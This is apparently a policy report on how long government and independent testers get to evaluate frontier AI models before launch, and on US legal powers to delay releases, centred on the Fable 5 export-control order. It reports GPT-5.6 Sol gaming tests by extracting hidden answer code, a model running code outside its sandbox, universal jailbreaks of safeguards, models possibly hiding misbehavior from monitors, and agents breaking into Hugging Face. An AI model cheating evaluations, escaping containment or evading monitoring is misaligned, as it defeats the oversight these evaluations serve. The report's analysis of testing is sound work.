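| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days of testing; one week | CAISI's week included at least two or three days of red-teaming |
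| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Preliminary findings ten days after first access |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI; Apollo | Less than a week to evaluate | AISI had an early version; Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Four weeks | Three weeks of evaluation, which left out alignment, misuse, and biological and chemical risks |
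| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Two to three weeks | OpenAI counts 15 days of work, METR three weeks |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Tested an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Most of the work took place in a single week |

Where the testing time is public, neither AISI nor CAISI tested a model for more than eight days before launch. AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, but OpenAI did not publish how long they took. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outside testers have rarely had access to a model more than a few weeks before launch, and it cites AISI and CAISI as examples of unusually deep access.

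A full 30 days would therefore be a clear improvement on recent practice. But a developer could still comply with the order while giving AISI only three working days, as happened with Opus 4.6. Anthropic launched that model without the formal assessment that Apollo had felt unable to give, and a voluntary scheme would not have required Anthropic to wait.

The older cases are hard to compare. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023, and red teams worked on versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. That September, METR had only six days to evaluate o1-preview and twelve for the smaller o1-mini. These shorter periods don't necessarily show a steep decline, because OpenAI's early figures cover a whole programme with many experts, while METR's cover one organisation's access to one model.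 Since then the periods have varied with no obvious trend.

### What uses up the time

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, gives at least 20 business days (about four weeks) as an appropriate period for most evaluations. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers with one to three weeks can run public benchmarks and try familiar attacks, which is enough to find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the new model, build the software the model needs to work as an agent, or repeat tests that went wrong.

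An alarming result after one week can therefore be strong evidence of danger, but a reassuring one is only weak evidence of safety, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring out what the model can do. Researchers call this work elicitation, and it can take days of changing prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance.

Even a well-designed test needs many repetitions. AISI had GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Sol completed all 32 steps in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for Sol's true success rate runs from about 35% to 93%. Halving that range would take roughly four times as many attempts. Some tests also take a long time to run. In OpenAI's search for flaws in well-defended software, the model ran for several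 days at a time.

Models that cheat on tests have made testing more work. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

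METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated such attempts. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, and relied partly on other results from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Better tasks might have settled the matter, but evaluators rarely have time to design them in a short window.

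SecureBio could run its existing biology evaluations on GPT-5.5 in eight days. Measuring whether the model helps a beginner in a laboratory would take longer, because researchers would have to recruit volunteers, divide them into groups with and without the model, and wait while they carried out the experiments. Such a study would be hard to fit into 30 days even if the laboratory and the volunteers were ready on the first day.

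Testers also have to handle the model securely. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal for a larger American centre, notes that some tests need the model's full weights. A government that hosts the weights risks their theft, and a computing facility able to resist foreign intelligence services takes a long time to plan and build. Most testers avoid this by using the model on the developer's computers, but they still need to contain what it does. In one AISI test that was impossible to pass honestly, GPT-5.6 ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

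Starting earlier only partly solves the problem, because developers keep changing the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that the version testers receive 20 business days before a launch may differ too much from the one the public gets. Apollo received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later. Faster development makes this worse, and METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. A sensible schedule would give testers an early version to prepare their tests on and keep some days for the final one, which a rule that only counts days of access would not guarantee.

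### Staff and money

AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's $10 million. The often-quoted £100 million was AISI's initial funding, not a yearly sum, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Supporters of voluntary review have warned about queues by citing six releases in three months, a rate of 24 a year. If each centre spent its entire budget on testing those 24 models, CAISI would have a little over $400,000 per model and AISI about $3.3 million. The real sums are smaller because both centres also do research and other work.

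CAISI has completed more evaluations than its budget would suggest. It had finished more than 40 by May 2026, or about two a month if it did them all after signing its first agreements in August 2024. This roughly matches the pace of releases, though some of the evaluations were of models already on the market.

The Federation's proposal suggests that a well-staffed centre would need 80 to 150 technical staff, $67 million to $155 million a year, and another $155 million to $275 million to set up. Assuming an employee costs $250,000 a year, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computers. Under the proposal, recruiting the technical staff would take 12 to 18 months, so even generous funding from Congress would not solve the problem before the next few models are released.

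Computing power can also limit testing. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip. The Federation cites an estimate that a secure government cluster would need 128 to 512 modern chips. If those chips were only as fast as an A100, a 512-chip cluster would take 57 days to repeat OpenAI's search. Chips twice as fast would still take four weeks. Government testers don't need to repeat all of a company's work, but they can't check a search on that scale in one week.

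Khan worries that testers could be overloaded under OpenAI's blueprint, and the same concern applies to a voluntary window. Two extra weeks help a centre little if its staff are busy with another company's model.

### Repairs can take longer than tests

Once testers find a danger, the developer might need to strengthen the model's safeguards, improve its own security or retrain the model. Owners of vulnerable software might need to repair it before attackers can use the model against them.

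Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone training its next frontier model is the best recent indication of how long a developer's part can take. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

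Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. It moved more than 100 technical employees to such work from the teams that make its models more capable, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). So even with a large, expert staff, Anthropic expected to need at least six weeks.

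The comparison with a review before release is imperfect. Johnson described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, but they apply to the training of a model that doesn't exist yet, and Anthropic's current models remain available. Fixing a finished model could take much less time if the developer only has to close one gap in its safeguards, or more if it has to retrain the model.

In a closer parallel, Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company found that its misuse classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Amodei gave no end date, and the pause will last until the classifiers improve. A developer may therefore not know at the start how long a repair will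 take.

Repairs can also create new problems that need testing. The government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. When Anthropic brought the model back, it had a new classifier to block dangerous hacking requests. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, according to Anthropic. But the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, a problem the company then had to work on.

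Software owners face a bigger backlog. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 sent to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

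These figures probably overstate the danger, because many flaws are minor, some reports were recent and maintainers may have repaired software without anyone updating the ledger. They also don't measure how long an average repair takes. If all 217 repairs came in the seven months after Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April, maintainers made about 31 a month, and at that rate they would need 13 years to clear the rest. They may well speed up, but it seems very unlikely that a few more weeks of notice would let them finish before a launch.

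### A calendar for 7, 30 and 90 days

Suppose a developer gives CAISI a model on 1 March, and testers find that its safeguards fail to block requests for help with serious cyberattacks. The developer agrees to improve the safeguards before launch. The calendar below uses published durations where they exist.

| Step | Length | Dates | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange secure access and set up the tests | 3 days | 1–3 March | Assumption |
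| Test the model | 28 days | 4–31 March | The EU code's 20 business days |
| Interpret the results and decide what to do | 7 days | 1–7 April | Assumption |
| Strengthen the safeguards | 42 days | 8 April–19 May | Anthropic's six-week delay, as a rough stand-in |
| Test the new safeguards | 7 days | 20–26 May | CAISI's one-week windows |

The whole process takes 87 days. With a 7-day window, the developer would launch on 8 March, after four days of testing. The testers might already have found the weakness, but officials would have had no time to discuss it.

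With a 30-day window, the launch would fall on 31 March, the last day of testing. The government would know nearly everything it was going to learn, but nobody would have decided what to do. A 90-day window would run until 30 May, leaving three days to spare. If the repair took eight weeks instead of six, the 90-day window would be 11 days too short.

A developer can start repairs before testing ends, so the process could take less time than the calendar shows. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, changing its safeguards as the four private red teams reported their findings. If the developer in the example began repairs on 11 March, after a week of testing, and still needed six weeks, it would finish on 21 April and the testers would finish a week later. The whole process would take 59 days, almost twice the order's maximum.

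A simpler case can fit into 30 days. If testers who know the developer's systems need one day to set up, eight days to test (as AISI had with Opus 4.5) and two days to get a decision, 19 days remain. If the final tests take seven of those, the developer has 12 days for the repair, which might be enough to block a few specific jailbreaks but would not be enough to retrain the model.

Testing for biological risks could make the process much longer. If officials wanted a study with human volunteers and it took eight weeks (also an assumption), the testing stage would double and the full calendar would come to 115 days.

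How much notice a government needs also depends on whether it can get the launch postponed. If the developer will wait, or the law can make it wait, the notice period only has to cover setting up, testing and deciding, which takes 38 days in the full calendar and 11 in the simple one. The developer can then make repairs before releasing the model. If officials can't count on a postponement, the repairs also have to be finished by the planned launch date. So a government with 40 days' notice and a power to delay could be better placed than one with 80 days and no such power.

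None of these schedules includes time for hospitals or banks to repair their software. Executive Order 14409 leaves those repairs to the trusted partners, who receive the model only after the government's period has ended.

### The case for short windows

Testing can continue after launch, and a developer can release a model in stages. Supporters of short notice periods can accept everything in the calendar and still argue that much of the work should happen after release. OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. It launched GPT-5.6 with strict safeguards, planned to adjust them as it learned from real use, and kept running automated attacks on the model after launch.

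AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 give this view some support. In every round of testing, the institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many dangerous requests. It often needed only hours to develop one, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block each one that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A few more weeks of testing before launch would probably have uncovered more jailbreaks and led to more fixes without making the model secure. On this view, it makes more sense to keep testing for as long as the model is in use.

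The same results can also count against an early launch, because if experts can break the safeguards within hours, attackers might do so soon after release. Attackers would have a harder time than AISI, which could see the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, the exact wording of its policies and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had caught. OpenAI also monitors accounts for suspicious behavior and can suspend them. But the government would want some evidence before launch of how hard an attack would be under these conditions.

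Delaying a release also has drawbacks, especially in cybersecurity. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and repairing flaws than at using them in real attacks, so wide access could help defenders more than attackers for now. The security company Irregular used the model to find a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system that let users with read-only access change or delete data. While defenders wait for such a tool, somebody else may find flaws like this first. OpenAI expects the defenders' advantage to shrink as models get better at attacking, so waiting may do more harm now than it would later.

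A staged release is meant to give defenders that help early while keeping the model from most attackers. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The general launch followed 13 days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI classed as "critical" in cybersecurity, went to selected organisations in September and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days". However, OpenAI kept the model's most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

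Holding back particular abilities seems more useful than a few days' head start. In 13 days a bank could use a new model to find flaws in its own systems and fix the worst of them. But judging by VulnCheck's count, it would still be waiting for fixes to much of the software it had bought from others. A longer first stage would help only if maintainers had enough people to deal with the reports. Restricting the most dangerous functions to vetted users doesn't require maintainers to finish by a certain date, but it does rely on safeguards that AISI has repeatedly broken.

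Long windows would also cost developers money. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, so a 90-day hold on one company's model could erase its lead. The effect would be much smaller if the same rule applied to every company. Charnock and colleagues add that developers have to pay staff to supervise and support the testers for as long as the testers have access.

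More days would not answer every question about a model, either. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, since OpenAI's monitoring could catch it. A future model that misbehaved less might be safer, or it might have learned to hide its misbehavior. METR considers it impossible to tell which through traditional pre-release testing, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes work of this kind, a three-week exercise METR carried out inside Anthropic. Such work examines the company's systems as well as one finished model, so much of it could take place before the review window opens.

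The argument for short windows is strongest for a model that stays on the developer's computers, reaches the public in stages and has safeguards the developer can update overnight. It fails for a model whose weights the developer publishes, because all testing and repairs must then happen before launch. A 90-day window would be easiest to justify for these open models, but the White House's framework reportedly exempts them.

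## Whether US law allows the government to stop or delay a model

Officials would need less notice if they could delay a release, but no federal statute expressly gives anyone in the US government that power over AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to much the same effect on two models already on the market. Lawyers still disagree about whether it had the authority to do so.

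### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

The government tested the model before launch, but the length of its review window remains unknown. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that American officials, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had attacked Fable's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" in the weeks before launch. Twenty-five people working full time could put in 2,000 hours in two weeks, and Anthropic didn't say when the officials started or how many of the hours were theirs. *License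 to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, dates the government's preview to shortly after Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, which would leave at most a week before launch.

The order came after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon's security team reportedly took the findings to the White House, according to InfoQ (2026).

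In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) gives two accounts of what came next. David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the order was a last resort. Anthropic said that the finding was narrow and minor, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes his threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties".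 Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

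The legal restriction on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, but users were without the model for 19 days, until 1 July, which is why some sources say 18 and others 19. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds the period down. The organisations on Lutnick's list waited at least 14 days for Mythos 5.

Anthropic spent part of that time checking whether the Amazon finding revealed anything special about Fable 5. It reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code for exploiting the single flaw. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The Cato Institute argued that if hacking ability justified the restriction,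 the administration should restrict many more models from other companies.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had evaluated the risk itself and pointed to CAISI as the office that does such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered even the original safeguards extremely strong. Officials may have had other evidence that they could not publish. The public evidence favors Anthropic on this particular finding, though most of it comes from Anthropic.

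### What Lutnick's letter relied on

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which civilian goods, software and technology a company may export only with a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually sets licence requirements by publishing a rule for a type of product, such as advanced chips.

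With an is-informed letter, BIS skips that stage. It privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement applies at once, without public comment. Kessler told the committee that such a letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that they had not reviewed this letter.

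These letters are common in the chip trade, and Nvidia received some in 2025 about exports to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says they usually concern particular customers and often come before a wider public rule. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was far broader because it applied to every foreign national.

He cited section 744.22 of the regulations to justify that breadth. The section lets BIS require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this finding some factual basis. However, it finds no precedent for using such a risk to impose a worldwide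 licence requirement regardless of a user's country and purpose.

The letter left Americans free to use both models, and a Russian intelligence officer can pose as a customer in Ohio as easily as in Canada. This weakens an argument Commerce could make, that a ban on Russian users alone would be useless because the officer could easily pose as a customer in Canada.

Lutnick also cited a section of the Act itself, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they read in the same section, and if not, why it thought it could skip that process. Kessler's testimony about is-informed letters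 answers this question for the regulation, but not obviously for the Act.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

All these provisions concern exports and similar transfers. If Anthropic exports nothing when a foreigner types a question into Fable 5, Commerce had no power to require a licence, however dangerous the model was.

Export regulations cover sending something out of the country. They also cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This counts as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not considered foreign persons.

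Lutnick's letter required a licence whether a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa copied Fable's weights or only used the model. If Anthropic hired her and let her copy the weights, it would probably be releasing technology to her, and so exporting it to Canada even though nothing crossed a border. If she worked for a bakery and asked Fable to write a menu, she would receive only the menu and would not see the model's weights, source code or design.

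Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the bakery case is not a release. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. Using a model reveals less about the underlying technology than receiving a program's object code does.

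BIS has taken a similar view of cloud computing. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which a company doesn't export software by letting people use it remotely. Software companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and they were still on the bureau's website when the firm published its analysis at the end of June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters evidently thought BIS needed the extra authority, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

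In the government's favor, Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that export controls have covered software and electronic transmissions for decades. Commerce only has to show that access to a model can be an export, not that the model itself can be.

One argument for this relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way, so Commerce could argue that access gradually transfers the technology. But the same reasoning would make object code a deemed export. It also applies much better to a laboratory that sends millions of questions than to an ordinary business.

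Rozenshtein describes another argument the government could make. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and that might include some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack tool. Those answers do reach the user. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and didn't name any controlled item that their answers would help to build. To justify blocking every answer to stop a few, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which the two sides dispute.

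Rozenshtein concludes that the legal basis is plausible, while the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "novel and uncertain". But both treat the weights as the easiest thing to control and ordinary use of the model as the hardest. A letter that covered only the weights would be much easier to defend in court, but it would have left Fable 5 online, since customers never receive the weights.

Even under the government's own reading of the law, its power to stop a model depends on foreigners having access to it. The June letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans. They lost access to the models only because the company couldn't distinguish them from other users. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer that could make this distinction could respond to a similar letter by launching in the United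 States on schedule and excluding foreign users.

Commerce could send a letter before a launch as easily as after one, if it knew about the model. The immediate effect would be on the developer's staff, because foreign researchers who handle the weights would have to stop work until they had a licence. Rozenshtein notes that some of them may be the people best able to fix whatever worries the government.

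Timing matters more for open models, because the regulations exempt software that its owner has already published. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic could have tried this defence for Fable 5, though it seems an awkward fit for a model that people could use but never download. The exemption fits published weights very well, so Commerce could not require a licence after publication. It might be able to require one before then, but a developer would reply that the exemption protects the act of publishing.

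### Legion Legaltech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its product on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June the company sued in the federal court in Washington, D.C., calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

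Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a temporary block in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the law on emergency economic powers. Because Legion's developers were abroad, the judge would have had to consider not only deemed exports but also whether Anthropic sends something out of the country when a person in Toronto gets an answer from a computer in the United States.

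A legal challenge to an export control decision is hard to win, even with good arguments. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to show that the Commerce Department exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution, not just that it reasoned badly or ignored evidence. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security.

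The case never got that far because Legion dropped it in July, after regaining access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented Legion. There is no reported ruling on whether using a model is an export. If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that the case was moot, meaning the judge had nothing left to decide. Courts make an exception for short disputes that are likely to happen again, and Lutnick's statement that he might reimpose the controls would have helped Legion argue for that exception.

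Any later challenge is likely to run into the same problem. A developer under such an order loses sales every day and faces criminal penalties for ignoring it, so it has good reason to negotiate. If the talks succeed, the dispute ends before a judge can rule. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may bring companies faster and better results than litigation.

### Emergency powers, defence production, procurement and the states

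The government could try other laws. The table compares them with export controls in three cases: a model still in the laboratory, a launch to users inside the United States, and weights that anyone can download.

| Legal power | Unreleased model | Release inside the US | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Yes for foreign access to the weights | Foreign users only, and disputed for remote use | No, once published |
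| Emergency economic powers | Only for dealings that involve a foreign interest | Not for purely American dealings | Doubtful, because of the exemption for information |
| Defense Production Act | Can compel reports and perhaps priority for government orders | No clear power to forbid it | No |
| Procurement and supply-chain law | Can refuse to buy it | Covers only government agencies and their contractors | Can bar official use but not copying |
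| State law | Can require some reports on internal use | Only through a court, if the developer broke the law | Can penalise the developer but not recall the weights |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. Once the president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the government may block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The Treasury has used the Act to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so a ban on serving a model to foreigners would avoid the argument about what counts as a release.

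Congress barred the president from using the Act to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films, a limit that export law lacks. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers belong in that category, and a developer could argue the same about published weights.

The Harvard Law Review essay also considers Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order on communications technology. It finds a poor fit because the order covers technology coming into the United States from foreign adversaries, while Anthropic's models go from the United States to other countries. A president could declare a new emergency, but the emergency power would still have to apply to something foreign, so it would largely not cover an American company that launched a model only to Americans.

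The Defense Production Act looks more promising at first because it applies to domestic industry. A later president could use its power to collect information, as Biden did, to demand reports on models that nobody outside the company has seen. Its better-known power lets the president put national defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. The government might use this to demand computing time or staff for its own tests, which could slow a launch that needed the same people.

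A ban on release is much harder to justify under the Act. To control a material's distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. A company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow, so a model isn't scarce in the way steel was during the Korean War. Keeping it from the public also wouldn't help the armed forces get more of it. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

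Procurement law gives officials wide control over what the government itself uses. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

The courts have so far reached opposite results. In late August a federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. The case in Washington concerns a separate designation under a rarely used procurement statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains. In September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit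 upheld the Pentagon's decision in that case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic has since asked the court to reconsider.

Neither designation could keep a model off the market. The one the Washington court upheld bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, MeriTalk reports. Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public while that designation was in force. A company that depended on military customers might postpone a launch to avoid being designated, but a company with none would have little reason to.

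In the California case, the government's lawyers also told the judge that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If judges accept this argument, they may defer more to officials who distrust a model. But the argument is hard to reconcile with Kessler's assurance that the government had assessed the risks of Fable 5 for itself.

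States come closest to having a general power over releases, because their authority doesn't depend on there being a foreign customer or a defence contract. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concentrate on disclosure and don't use this power. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the state's attorney general ask a court for an injunction.

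A state attorney general can still sue under older laws on consumer protection or public nuisance and ask a judge to stop a release. Winning before launch would be difficult because the state would need evidence about a model its officials have no right to test. The developer would also argue that one state can't decide what the whole country may use. If the developer ran the model on its own computers, a judge could perhaps limit the order to users in that state, but this would be impossible if people could download the weights.

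### The disclaimer in Executive Order 14409

Lutnick's letter is consistent with the licensing disclaimer in Executive Order 14409. The disclaimer covers only section 3 of the order, and an executive order can't repeal the 2018 export law that Lutnick was using. Trump could have told Lutnick not to use that law against AI models, but the order didn't change agencies' existing powers.

Voluntary testing doesn't protect a developer from those powers either. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before launch and still received the letter. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the order.

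Lutnick lifted the controls on terms that tie Anthropic's voluntary cooperation more closely to the government's compulsory powers. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists Anthropic's commitments in the letter of 30 June: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The detailed terms are secret, and the letter offers no hearing or appeal if the department decides that Anthropic has broken them.

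Anthropic announced at the same time that it would give officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before broad release. It did not promise a minimum number of days or say that it would wait for the government's conclusions. If Lutnick asked it to wait, though, Anthropic would have to weigh a few weeks' delay against the risk of another letter. It could not be sure a court would rule on that letter in time.

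Some members of Congress want to replace this arrangement with an explicit power. In July Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the June letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) links the bill to the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face that month. Export law would have been of little use against the break-in, because the agents were running inside an American company that had not exported them.

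## Releases slowed at the government's request

A government can delay a release by asking, at least briefly and when the developer expects to launch soon anyway. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Although no law required it to agree, OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies first and released it to the public 13 days later. The White House's objection in April to Anthropic's plan to let more organisations use Mythos Preview had a much less lasting effect.

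### The objection to widening Mythos Preview

By late April about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic wanted to add about 70 more. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 29 April that the White House opposed the expansion, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

The administration had two reasons, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about misuse, and a small group of unauthorised users had already got into the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the model for the government agencies using it, including the National Security Agency.

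The government's worry about computing power was a customer's complaint about sharing a scarce service, and had nothing to do with whether the model was dangerous. The government was also judging whether other customers could safely have the model.

Five weeks later, Anthropic expanded access by more than it had planned. On 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, it announced access for 150 more organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it planned to expand access further, starting with more providers of essential infrastructure.

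It is unclear whether officials had dropped their objection by then, whether Anthropic had found more computing power, or whether it went ahead regardless. The objection may have caused a delay of less than five weeks, since Anthropic would have needed some of that time anyway to vet the new users.

### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, including at meetings between Altman and the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company thought it might have to release the model in stages, but did not expect the government to approve customers one by one.

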